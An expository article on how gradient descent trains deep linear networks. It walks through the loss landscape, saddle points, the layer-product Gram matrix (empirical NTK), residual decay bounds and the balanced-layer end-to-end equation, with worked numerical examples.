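# Training dynamics of deep linear networks and the Gram matrix that governs their error

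## Deep linear networks and the error they are trained to reduce

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear functions. An ordinary network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. A deep linear network only does the multiplication. Because a product of matrices is another matrix, extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute, and hardly anyone uses such networks for practical work. Theorists use them as a test case because training one is still a nonlinear problem with many of the features of ordinary deep learning, but the mathematics stays tractable, as Wendin and Altafini (2025) stress in their survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*.

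Training aims to reduce the error, which is the difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers. How fast the error shrinks, and which parts of it shrink first, depends at each moment on the Gram matrix. With a single layer, this matrix depends only on the input data and stays constant, so the whole course of training is predictable. With several layers, it also depends on the weights, so it changes as they do.

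### Outputs, residual and loss

Take n training examples. Their inputs are the columns of a matrix X with d_x rows, and the correct outputs are the columns of a matrix Y with d_y rows. A network with N layers has weight matrices W_1 to W_N. Between one matrix and the next sits a hidden layer of m numbers, and m is the network's width. For all the examples at once, the outputs are

F = W_N ··· W_1 X = WX.

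The end-to-end matrix W is the product of all the layers' weight matrices. The residual R = F − Y is the network's outputs minus the targets, with a column for each example and a row for each output. Training lowers the squared loss L = ½‖R‖², half the sum of R's squared entries.

Gradient descent does this in small steps. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and moves every weight matrix a little way in the opposite direction:

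W_j(t+1) = W_j(t) − η ∂L/∂W_j.

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If we define time as η times the number of steps and let η shrink toward zero, the updates become the differential equation dW_j/dt = −∂L/∂W_j, called gradient flow. Theorists often prefer gradient flow because differential equations are easier to solve than step-by-step recursions, but real training takes finite steps, and the difference can be large.

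### The linear algebra

A vector v is an eigenvector of a square matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if v is nonzero and Mv = λv, so M only rescales v. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples the vector (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so any vector can be split into parts along them, and the matrix multiplies each part by the corresponding eigenvalue.

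A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently if M has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix above is positive semidefinite, but the one with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is not, since its eigenvalues are 3 and −1. Every matrix of the form AᵀA is positive semidefinite because vᵀAᵀAv is the squared length of Av. AᵀA is the Gram matrix of A's columns, and its (i, j) entry is the inner product of columns i and j.

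The singular value decomposition extends the idea of eigenvalues to matrices that need not be square or symmetric. It factors a matrix A as USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular unit columns and S is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the nonnegative singular values. A sends each column of V to the matching column of U multiplied by the singular value. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (2, 0) sends (0, 1) to (3, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 2), so its singular values are 3 and 2. The eigenvalues of AᵀA are the squares of the singular values, which are 9 and 4 here. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values.

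Vectorization, written vec(A), stacks the columns of a matrix A into one vector, so the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) becomes (1, 3, 2, 4). The Kronecker product A ⊗ B replaces each entry a of A with the block aB. If A is diag(4, 1), the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and I is the 2 × 2 identity, then A ⊗ I = diag(4, 4, 1, 1). The two operations are related by the rule vec(ABC) = (Cᵀ ⊗ A) vec(B), so multiplying B by A on the left and C on the right is the same as multiplying vec(B) by a single large matrix.

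### One layer, solved in full

With N = 1 the network is ordinary linear regression. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is RXᵀ, so gradient descent updates the weights by W(t+1) = W(t) − ηR(t)Xᵀ. Multiply both sides by X and subtract Y. The left side becomes the new residual, the right side contains only the old one, and the weights drop out:

R(t+1) = R(t)(I − ηXᵀX).

In vectorized form, this is vec(R(t+1)) = (I − ηK) vec(R(t)), with K = XᵀX ⊗ I. K is the Gram matrix for one layer and contains one copy of XᵀX for each output. The components of the residual along the eigenvectors of XᵀX evolve independently. A component with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step, so after t steps it has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ.

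Suppose there are two examples, with inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1). Then XᵀX = diag(4, 1), and each eigendirection is the error on one example. With η = 0.2 the factors are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. After ten steps about 0.0000001 of the first error remains, and about 0.107 of the second. Training time depends on the slower direction, and a larger learning rate helps only up to a point. At η = 0.4 the factors are −0.6 and 0.6, so both errors fall to about 0.006 of their initial size in ten steps, with the first changing sign at each step. At η = 0.5 the first factor is −1, so that error keeps changing sign without shrinking. At larger η it grows. In general the method is stable only if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

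Gradient flow gives dR/dt = −RXᵀX, so the part of the error along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−λt). Ten steps of size 0.2 correspond to t = 2, when the flow leaves 0.0003 of the error in the fast direction and 0.135 in the slow one. This approximates gradient descent fairly well in the slow direction, but in the fast direction, where ηλ = 0.8 is far from small, it overestimates the remaining error by a factor of more than three thousand.

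An eigenvalue can also be zero, and at least one must be when there are more examples than input dimensions. The error along the corresponding eigenvector v never changes, because Xv = 0 and so Rv = WXv − Yv = −Yv whatever the weights are. This is the part of the targets that no linear map of the inputs can fit. Gradient descent removes the rest of the error and converges to the least-squares solution.

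### What changes with a second layer

A deep linear network replaces W with a product of layers. The rank of the product cannot exceed the width of the narrowest layer, so a network with a narrow hidden layer cannot represent some maps. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of d_x and d_y, the network can represent any W, because one layer can apply W while the others pass their inputs along unchanged. The lowest achievable loss is then the same as for one layer, but the loss as a function of the weights has a different shape.

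The loss of a deep linear network can be non-convex even when each layer is a single number. *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) gives an example with two such layers, v and w, and with input 1 and target 1, so that the loss is ½(1 − vw)². The loss is zero along the whole curve vw = 1, which includes the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but it is ½ at the origin, halfway between them. A convex function, one shaped like a bowl, could not rise between two of its lowest points. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) extends the result to any depth of two or more. When all the weights are zero, the gradient is zero, and a convex function has its minimum wherever its gradient is zero. So the loss is not convex unless the zero map is the best fit.

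Every local minimum of a linear network's loss is global, so gradient descent cannot get trapped at a point that is lower than its surroundings but higher than the best value, as it can with other non-convex losses. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved this in 1989 for two layers with a hidden layer narrower than the input and output, and they conjectured it for deeper networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the conjecture for any depth and any widths. The proof assumes that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that a certain matrix built from the data has distinct eigenvalues. Lejay and colleagues now need to assume only that the inputs span the whole input space. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, extended the result to every convex differentiable loss, provided, as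 Wendin and Altafini summarise the condition, that the network has no bottleneck layer.

### Saddles, flat and otherwise

The remaining critical points are saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises or stays level in others. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, described all of them under Kawaguchi's assumptions. At any point where the gradient is zero, the end-to-end matrix contains some components of the least-squares solution at full strength and none of the others. For example, if the inputs satisfy XXᵀ = I and the least-squares solution has singular values 3 and 1, the loss at such a point, apart from a constant that no linear map can remove, can only be 5 (neither component), 4.5 (only the weak one), 0.5 (only the strong one) or 0 (both).

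Saddles differ in how easily a training run can leave them. A strict saddle has a direction of negative curvature, meaning that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has a negative eigenvalue there. Every saddle is strict in a network with two layers, but Kawaguchi showed that some are not when there are three or more. (Kawaguchi counts the input as a layer, so the "three-layer" networks in that paper have two weight matrices.) In the example above, the saddles at 4.5 are strict at any depth, while with three or more layers some of those at 5 and 0.5 are strict and others are not. Achour and colleagues show that a saddle is non-strict if the end-to-end matrix holds the strongest components and at least three layers have the same rank as that matrix.

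When each layer is a single number, the two-layer loss is ½(1 − vw)², and its Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The three-layer loss is ½(1 − uvw)², and its second derivatives at the origin are all zero because its lowest-order non-constant term is −uvw. If all the weights start at 0.01 and follow gradient flow, they stay equal, and their common value u obeys du/dt = u(1 − u²) with two weights and du/dt = u²(1 − u³) with three. Reaching u = 0.5 takes about 4 units of time with two weights and about 98 with three.

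Something similar happens in larger networks. Achour and colleagues fitted five-layer linear networks to random data with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight. They started each run near a saddle, at a distance of about a tenth of the saddle's norm. Runs that began near a strict saddle left it quickly, while those near a non-strict one typically stayed on a plateau for many epochs (passes through the data). Someone watching only the loss could mistake such a plateau for the end of training.

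### From the surface to the path

For a time, the main hope for a convergence theory was to study the shape of the loss surface. General theorems guarantee that gradient methods reach a global minimum of a smooth function if every local minimum is global and every saddle point is strict. Linear networks meet the first condition, but Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that the second provably fails for networks with three or more layers, so the theorems do not apply to them.

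Two papers close part of this gap. In *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018) proved that training trajectories converge to a critical point at any depth. For two layers and generic data, they also proved that almost every starting point leads to a global minimum, and they conjectured the same for deeper networks. In *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up*, Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025) showed that gradient flow from almost every starting point avoids a certain class of non-strict saddles, which includes the origin in the three-weight example. For matrix-valued layers, they showed that many saddles, including the all-zero one, satisfy the main condition of their theorem. The theorem also has a second condition, and it is still only conjectured that this condition can be dropped.

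Even a complete proof that gradient descent avoids getting trapped would not show how quickly it converges. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studied networks with one number per layer and found that gradient descent from standard random starts can need a number of steps exponential in the depth, even though nothing on the error surface traps the weights permanently. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) concluded that properties of the surface alone are not enough to prove global convergence.

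The alternative is to follow the weights from a given start. Arora and colleagues argue that the loss surface matters only near the paths an optimizer can take, which may be a negligible part of the space. Zhang and Peyré (2026) use this approach in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* to prove that gradient flow reduces the excess loss of wide two-layer networks exponentially. If the initial weights have variance σ², the rate is at least 4σ² times a constant that depends on the loss. This guaranteed rate falls as σ shrinks, which is consistent with the slow escape from the origin.

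Such proofs track some form of the multi-layer counterpart of XᵀX ⊗ I. If its smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant throughout training under gradient flow, the residual shrinks exponentially, even if the loss has saddle points elsewhere.

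## How the Gram matrix arises from the product of layers

For one layer, multiplying the weight update by X gave the Gram matrix XᵀX ⊗ I, which doesn't depend on the weights. With several layers the Gram matrix does depend on the weights, but nearly the same algebra works. The derivation here follows *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* by Simon Du and Wei Hu, which uses it to prove that gradient descent converges when the network is wide enough.

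### From the layers' gradients to the residual

Let W_{j:i} denote the product W_j W_{j−1} ··· W_i, so that W_{N:1} is the end-to-end matrix W. For layer i, W_{i−1:1} is the product of all the layers before it and W_{N:i+1} is the product of all the layers after it. A product of no layers is the identity matrix.

Change W_i by a small matrix D and leave the other layers alone. The outputs then change by exactly W_{N:i+1} D W_{i−1:1}X, because they are linear in each layer taken by itself. To first order, the loss changes by the sum of the entrywise products of this matrix with the residual R. Rearranging the sum to isolate D gives the gradient for layer i:

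G_i = ∂L/∂W_i = W_{N:i+1}ᵀ R (W_{i−1:1}X)ᵀ.

For example, with two layers, G_1 = W_2ᵀRXᵀ and G_2 = R(W_1X)ᵀ. Wendin and Altafini use the same expression for gradient flow, and *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) bases its finite-step analysis on it.

One step of gradient descent replaces every W_i by W_i − ηG_i at the same time, so the new end-to-end matrix is

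W(t+1) = (W_N − ηG_N)(W_{N−1} − ηG_{N−1}) ··· (W_1 − ηG_1).

Multiplying out the brackets produces 2ᴺ terms. One term contains no gradient and equals W(t). N terms contain exactly one gradient, and therefore one factor of η. Put all the others, which contain two or more gradients, into a matrix E(t):

W(t+1) = W(t) − η Σ_i W_{N:i+1} G_i W_{i−1:1} + E(t).

Now insert the formula for G_i, multiply on the right by X and subtract Y from both sides:

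R(t+1) = R(t) − η Σ_i W_{N:i+1}W_{N:i+1}ᵀ R(t) (W_{i−1:1}X)ᵀ(W_{i−1:1}X) + E(t)X.

In each term of the sum, R(t) has one matrix on its left and another on its right. The rule vec(ABC) = (Cᵀ ⊗ A) vec(B) combines the two into a single matrix that multiplies vec(R). Leaving out E(t) for the moment, the result is

vec(R(t+1)) ≈ (I − ηK(t)) vec(R(t)),

K(t) = Σ_i (W_{i−1:1}X)ᵀ(W_{i−1:1}X) ⊗ W_{N:i+1}W_{N:i+1}ᵀ.

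K is an nd_y × nd_y matrix, with one row and one column for each combination of a training example and an output. When N = 1, both layer products are identity matrices and K reduces to XᵀX ⊗ I. At any depth, K is positive semidefinite because it is a sum of positive semidefinite terms. Each term is a Kronecker product of two positive semidefinite matrices, and its eigenvalues are products of their eigenvalues, so none are negative.

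### Two weights and one example

In the smallest case, f = w₂w₁x with one training example, every quantity is a single number. If x = y = 1, both weights are 0.1 and η = 0.1, the output is 0.01 and the residual is −0.99. Layer 1 contributes w₂² = 0.01 to K and layer 2 contributes w₁² = 0.01, so K = 0.02. The formula predicts a new residual of −0.99 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.02) = −0.98802.

In the exact calculation, both gradients are −0.99 × 0.1 = −0.099, so both weights move to 0.1099. Their product is 0.01208, and the residual is −0.98792. The gap of about 0.0001 from the first-order estimate is E, which here equals η²G₂G₁ = 0.01 × 0.0098.

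When both weights are near 1, K is near 2, a hundred times its starting value of 0.02. The same learning rate then removes about a fifth of the remaining error at each step, instead of 0.2 percent. If K had stayed at 0.02, gradient descent would have needed 342 steps to bring the residual from −0.99 to −0.5. It needs only 24 because K grows with the weights and is about 1 when the residual reaches −0.5.

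### What the two factors of each term measure

The matrix (W_{i−1:1}X)ᵀ(W_{i−1:1}X) is the forward factor of layer i. Its (p, q) entry is the inner product of the inputs that layer i receives for training examples p and q. A large entry means that the earlier layers have made the two examples similar, so changing W_i to correct the output for one also changes the output for the other. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, call the same matrix, divided by the width, the layer's feature kernel. In the infinitely wide random networks they study, every layer's feature kernel starts out equal to XᵀX/d_x, so the layers initially add nothing to the similarities already present in the inputs.

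The backward factor, W_{N:i+1}W_{N:i+1}ᵀ, has a row and a column for each output. It measures how strongly a change in layer i's output affects the final outputs. If the later layers have small weights, the backward factor is small, and even a large correction at layer i barely changes the final outputs. The backward factor is the same for every example because the network is linear. With nonlinear functions between the layers, the effect of a change at layer i would also depend on the input.

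For a two-layer network with a single output, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, write K for a pair of inputs x and x′ as

xᵀW_1ᵀW_1x′ + ‖W_2‖² xᵀx′.

The term with ‖W_2‖² comes from training the first layer. It measures the similarity between raw inputs, which does not depend on the task. The term with W_1ᵀW_1 comes from training the second layer and measures the similarity between hidden representations, which training can change.

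For example, take the two inputs from the one-layer case, (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let W_1 have rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) and W_2 be the row (1, 0). The inputs are perpendicular, but the first layer maps them to (2, 0) and (1, 0), which point in the same direction. The first layer's term is diag(4, 1) and the second layer's term has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), so their sum K has rows (8, 2) and (2, 2).

The outputs are 2 and 1. If both targets are 1, the residual is (1, 0). One step with η = 0.01 changes it to about (0.92, −0.02), which reduces the error on the first example but introduces a small error on the second. A one-layer network with the same end-to-end matrix would have K = diag(4, 1), and the same step would give (0.96, 0). Here, depth speeds up the correction but also couples the two errors.

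### The scaling factor

Du and Hu's formula contains a constant, omitted above, because their network divides its output by √(mᴺ⁻¹d_y). All the weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, a random matrix like this with m rows multiplies the squared length of a vector by m. The N − 1 layers with m rows and the last layer with d_y rows would therefore multiply the squared length of an input by mᴺ⁻¹d_y on average, and dividing by the square root of this factor keeps outputs about as large as inputs at the start. *A Modular Analysis of Provable Acceleration via Polyak's Momentum* (Wang, Lin and Abernethy, 2021) uses the same scaling for the same reason.

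The constant enters K squared, once through the gradient and once through the outputs:

K = (1/(mᴺ⁻¹d_y)) Σ_i (W_{i−1:1}X)ᵀ(W_{i−1:1}X) ⊗ W_{N:i+1}W_{N:i+1}ᵀ.

At random initialization, the forward factor of layer i averages mⁱ⁻¹XᵀX and the backward factor averages mᴺ⁻ⁱ times the identity. The powers of m cancel, so each layer contributes XᵀX ⊗ I divided by d_y on average. Summed over the N layers, K averages N/d_y times XᵀX ⊗ I, the matrix for a one-layer network. Du and Hu describe training a deep linear network as similar to regression on data whose covariance is N times larger, so they divide the learning rate by N.

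Putting the constant into the initial weights instead would give the same initial outputs but a different K. With two scalar weights and f = c·w₂w₁, K is c²(w₁² + w₂²). Multiplying both weights by √c and dropping the factor c from f leaves the output unchanged, but K becomes c(w₁² + w₂²). A learning rate from a paper that uses one convention therefore does not carry over directly to a paper that uses the other.

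### The Gram matrix as a neural tangent kernel

A shorter argument gives the same matrix without using the layers. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to all the weights, with a row for each entry of vec(F) and a column for each weight. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀvec(R), so gradient descent changes the weights by −ηJᵀvec(R). To first order, the outputs change by J times the weight change, which is −ηJJᵀvec(R), so K must equal JJᵀ.

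Changing W_i by D changes the outputs by W_{N:i+1} D W_{i−1:1}X. In vectorized form, this change is J_i vec(D), where J_i = (W_{i−1:1}X)ᵀ ⊗ W_{N:i+1}. J consists of the blocks J_1 to J_N side by side, so JJᵀ = Σ_i J_iJ_iᵀ. Each J_iJ_iᵀ is layer i's term in K, so K = JJᵀ.

The argument with J also applies to nonlinear networks. For any differentiable model trained on squared loss, gradient flow obeys d vec(R)/dt = −JJᵀvec(R), as in *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid* (2023). Jacot and colleagues introduced JJᵀ in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Each entry is the inner product of the gradients of two outputs, so it is large when the same change of weights would move both outputs in the same direction. Linearity adds the explicit formula for K in terms of the layers.

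Many papers reserve the name NTK for the infinite-width limit. K is the finite-width version, often called the empirical NTK. With random initial weights, it converges to a nonrandom matrix as the layers widen. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves this for fully connected networks. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) notes that K is defined for one set of training points and one setting of the weights, and that it directly controls how the training error decays.

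The product in the opposite order, JᵀJ, has a row for each weight and the same nonzero eigenvalues as K. Up to constants, it is the network's empirical Fisher information matrix. *Neural Spectrum Alignment* (Kopitkov and Indelman, 2019) uses the two matrices to connect weight space to output space, since moving the weights along an eigenvector of JᵀJ moves the outputs along the matching eigenvector of K. When a network has far more weights than K has rows, most directions in weight space have no first-order effect on the training outputs.

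Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Empirical NTK*, find a related structure in any model whose weights act by matrix multiplication, including transformers. They factor the NTK of all the model's internal activity into a core and an operator that carries changes through the rest of the model. The core is the Gram matrix of everything the weights multiply, in a Kronecker product with the identity. In a deep linear network, the forward factors make up the core, and the products W_{N:i+1} carry the changes. The factorization is exact at finite width, but it describes one step at a time and does not predict a whole training run.

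### What the higher-order terms contain

The matrix E(t) is the sum of all products in which gradients replace the weights of two or more layers. With two layers, the only such product is η²G_2G_1. With three layers there are four, three with two gradients and one with three, and with ten layers there are 1,013. A product with s gradients carries a factor (−η)ˢ and contains the residual s times, because each gradient contains it once. While the weights stay bounded, these terms therefore shrink faster than the first-order term as the error falls.

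Greater width also helps keep the higher-order terms small. In the scaled network, Du and Hu bound a product with s gradients by an expression that contains m^(−(s−1)/2), so doubling the width m cuts the bound on the two-gradient products by about 30 percent. Under the conditions of their theorem, the higher-order terms change the norm of the residual by at most a sixth of ηλ_min(K)‖R‖, the reduction that the first-order term guarantees. Here λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue of K.

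Outside such conditions the terms can matter more. Kopitkov and Indelman trained a six-layer nonlinear network with 256 neurons per layer to reproduce an image of the Mona Lisa from 10,000 sampled points. The first-order prediction accounted for roughly 90 percent of the actual change in the outputs. A gap of that size at every step could add up over hundreds of thousands of steps, so the formula is more reliable for predicting the next step than the end of training.

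The higher-order terms contribute an error of order η² at each step. Covering a fixed amount of training time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total error is of order η and vanishes in the gradient flow limit η → 0. In that limit, the equation d vec(R)/dt = −K(t) vec(R) is exact.

### A bound on the residual

The exact equation gives a bound on the error even when K changes. Differentiate half the squared norm of the residual:

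d/dt ½‖R‖² = −vec(R)ᵀ K(t) vec(R) ≤ −λ_min(K(t)) ‖R‖².

The inequality holds because vᵀKv is at least λ_min(K)‖v‖² for every vector v. Dividing by ‖R‖² turns the left side into the derivative of log‖R‖, and integrating from 0 to t gives

‖R(t)‖ ≤ ‖R(0)‖ exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ_min(K(s)) ds).

If the smallest eigenvalue of K never drops below some λ > 0, the norm of the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt) and the loss at least as fast as e^(−2λt). Zhao emphasizes that K may change by any amount as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays at or above λ. The same argument with the largest eigenvalue shows that the norm cannot shrink faster than exp(−∫λ_max(K(s)) ds).

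For finite steps with η at most 1/λ_max(K(t)), the first-order part of the update multiplies the norm of the error by at most 1 − ηλ_min(K(t)), and the higher-order terms add at most the norm of E(t)X. Du and Hu bound these terms and obtain an overall factor of at most 1 − (5/6)ηλ_min(K(t)) per step.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the residual lies entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. In the example with two inputs, K has eigenvalues of about 8.6 and 1.4, so the bound guarantees a rate of only 1.4. But the residual (1, 0) lies mostly along the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, and its norm initially shrinks at a rate of 8. Kopitkov and Indelman conclude more generally that small eigenvalues do not slow convergence if the residual has no component along their eigenvectors.

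To use the bound, one needs a floor under λ_min(K), and the layers supply one. Because every term of K is positive semidefinite,

λ_min(K) ≥ Σ_i σ_min(W_{i−1:1}X)² σ_min(W_{N:i+1})²,

where σ_min is the smallest singular value, and counts as zero if the first matrix has dependent columns or the second has dependent rows. A single layer with a healthy term is enough for a positive floor.

K can also be zero when the error is large. The gradient vanishes exactly when Jᵀvec(R) = 0, which is equivalent to K vec(R) = 0. At a saddle point, the network still has removable error, but K multiplies that error by zero. With two scalar weights of 0.01, K is 0.0002. With three, K is 0.00000003, because each layer's term is the product of two squared weights. This is why the network with three weights takes much longer to escape from the origin.

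### Errors that no weights can remove

For many data sets, the smallest eigenvalue of K is zero throughout training, so the bound as stated gives no information. Every forward factor has the form Xᵀ(W_{i−1:1}ᵀW_{i−1:1})X, so it sends any vector v with Xv = 0 to zero, whatever the weights are. Whenever there are more examples than the rank of X, there are nonzero vectors of this kind, and they are perpendicular to the row space of X, the set of all linear combinations of its rows.

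As with one layer, the error along such a vector never shrinks. Suppose two examples have the same input, 1, but targets 0 and 2. The network must give both the same output, and the best such output is 1. This leaves a permanent residual of (1, −1) and a loss of 1.

Du and Hu first remove the difficulty by replacing X, which has rank r, with a matrix X̄ that has only r columns and satisfies X̄X̄ᵀ = XXᵀ. They also replace Y with W*X̄, where W* is a best-fitting linear map. These replacements change the loss only by a constant, the lowest loss any linear map can reach, so the gradients and the training path stay the same. In the example with duplicate inputs, X̄ is the single number √2, the new target is √2, and the loss is (w − 1)² + 1, where w is the end-to-end weight.

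After this replacement, the residual contains only the error that some linear map could remove. The smallest eigenvalue of the corresponding Gram matrix can be positive, and the bound applies to this part of the error.

### Why a changing K does not give a simple exponential

If K stayed fixed, the solution would be as simple as for one layer, with each component of the residual shrinking at its own constant rate. When K changes, t steps multiply the residual by

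(I − ηK(t−1)) ··· (I − ηK(1))(I − ηK(0)),

with later matrices on the left. In general the order of these matrices matters.

Under gradient flow, the scalar network's error at time t is its initial error times exp(−M(t)), where M(t) is the integral of K from 0 to t. This formula relies on numbers commuting, and it generally fails for matrices. The derivative of the exponential's second-order term, ½M², is ½(KM + MK), but the differential equation requires KM. The two are equal only if K(t) commutes with M(t).

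Computing the residual from the exponential of minus the integral of K can give a large error. Suppose K has rows (10, 0) and (0, 0) for one unit of time, and then rows (5, 5) and (5, 5) for another. A residual that starts at (1, 0) almost vanishes in the first period, and its final norm is about 0.00003. In the reverse order, the first period leaves about (0.5, −0.5) and the second removes only the first entry, so the final norm is about 0.5. The integral of K is the same in both orders, so the exponential gives a norm of about 0.02 for each, which is wrong in both cases.

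The correct solution is the Peano–Baker series, which Atanasov and colleagues use for networks with a time-varying kernel:

vec(R(t)) = [I − ∫₀ᵗ K(s₁) ds₁ + ∫₀ᵗ K(s₁) ∫₀^{s₁} K(s₂) ds₂ ds₁ − ···] vec(R(0)).

In every term, later times stand to the left of earlier ones. *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?* (2024) calls the same construction the time-ordered exponential. The series reduces to exp(−M(t)) if K changes only in overall size, so that K(t) = g(t)K₀ for some number g(t) and a fixed matrix K₀. Atanasov and colleagues expect this exponential to be approximately right whenever the eigenvectors of K stay close to those of its integral.

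Even the series can't predict training on its own, because it takes K(t) as known for all t, and K depends on the weights. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that a network that computes a linear map trains like a linear model. In a linear model K doesn't depend on the weights, but in a deep linear network it depends on the individual layers, not only on their product. For example, two scalar weights of 0.1 and 0.1 have the same product as 0.01 and 1, so both networks compute the same function and have the same residual, −0.99. But K is 0.02 for the first network and 1.0001 for the second, so the second learns about fifty times faster at that moment. R and K are enough to predict the next residual, but predicting the next K requires the individual layers.

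## Exact equations when the layers are balanced

If the layers are balanced, meaning that every pair of adjacent layers satisfies W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ, then K depends only on the end-to-end matrix W and the inputs X. Gradient flow keeps balanced layers balanced, so K can be predicted without tracking the individual layers.

### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, which is RXᵀ for squared loss. The gradient for layer j is then G_j = W_{N:j+1}ᵀ G W_{j−1:1}ᵀ. Multiply G_{j+1} on the left by W_{j+1}ᵀ, and G_j on the right by W_jᵀ. Both products equal W_{N:j+1}ᵀ G W_{j:1}ᵀ, so under gradient flow

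W_{j+1}ᵀ (dW_{j+1}/dt) = (dW_j/dt) W_jᵀ.

Adding each side to its own transpose gives the derivative of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} on the left and the derivative of W_jW_jᵀ on the right. The difference

D_j = W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ

therefore never changes. The argument works for any differentiable loss that depends on the layers only through their product.

With two scalar weights, the conserved quantity is w₂² − w₁². When the input and target are both 1, weights that both start at 0.1 stay equal and end at 1, where K = 2. If they instead start at w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 1, w₂² − w₁² stays at 0.9999 and they end at about 0.786 and 1.272, where K is about 2.24, so the two Gram matrices still differ after training.

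Gradient descent conserves D_j only approximately. Each step changes it by η²(G_{j+1}ᵀG_{j+1} − G_jG_jᵀ), so the drift over a fixed training time is of order η. Under gradient flow, weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero at rate λ, multiplies D_j by e^(−2λt).

### Why small random weights are nearly balanced

Random layers are not balanced relative to the size of their weights. For example, if two 100 × 100 layers have entries with standard deviation 0.001, then W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1}, W_jW_jᵀ and their difference each have a norm of about 0.0014. The difference stays at 0.0014 while the weights grow, so it is negligible by comparison once the layers have singular values near 1. Cohen and Razin describe this as the imbalance becoming smaller relative to the weights as training moves away from the origin.

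The argument applies only when the weights grow a great deal, so it does not cover wide networks that start with large weights. In the network of Du and Hu, for example, balance would require W_NᵀW_N to equal W_{N−1}W_{N−1}ᵀ. The first matrix has rank at most d_y because the last layer has only d_y rows, while the second has rank m at the start if the network has three or more layers.

Exact balance is still a convenient idealization, and it does not restrict what the network can compute. Any matrix W with singular value decomposition USVᵀ is the product of N balanced layers, each with singular values S^(1/N) and with singular vectors matched between adjacent layers. Starting every layer at the same multiple of the identity also gives exact balance.

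### The end-to-end equation

Balance makes the layers fit together. The left singular vectors of W_j are the right singular vectors of W_{j+1}, and the two layers have the same nonzero singular values. (If a singular value repeats, one can choose the vectors to match.) In the product W_N ··· W_1, the inner singular vectors cancel, so a singular value σ of W comes from a singular value σ^(1/N) in every layer. For the partial products, the same cancellation gives

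W_{N:i+1}W_{N:i+1}ᵀ = (WWᵀ)^((N−i)/N) and W_{i−1:1}ᵀW_{i−1:1} = (WᵀW)^((i−1)/N).

A fractional power of a positive semidefinite matrix keeps the eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power, and the zeroth power is the identity. Substituting these expressions into the gradient flow of the product gives the end-to-end equation that Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) derived in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*:

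dW/dt = −Σ_i (WWᵀ)^((N−i)/N) G (WᵀW)^((i−1)/N).

The individual layers no longer appear. Neither do the hidden widths, so in this setting a narrow network trains exactly like a wide one as long as it can represent the same maps. In vectorized form, the equation is vec(dW/dt) = −P_W vec(G), with

P_W = Σ_i (WᵀW)^((i−1)/N) ⊗ (WWᵀ)^((N−i)/N).

A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before each optimizer step. Training N balanced layers is therefore the same as training one layer with the preconditioner P_W, which changes as W does. When N = 1, P_W is the identity.

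The Gram matrix follows in two steps. The residual changes at the rate (dW/dt)X, and G = RXᵀ, so vectorizing both gives

K = (Xᵀ ⊗ I) P_W (X ⊗ I).

Depth affects K through P_W, and the data affect it through X. If the data are whitened, so that XXᵀ = I, K has the same nonzero eigenvalues as P_W. For two balanced scalar weights with product w, K = 2|w|x². This gives 0.02 when both weights are 0.1 and x = 1, as before.

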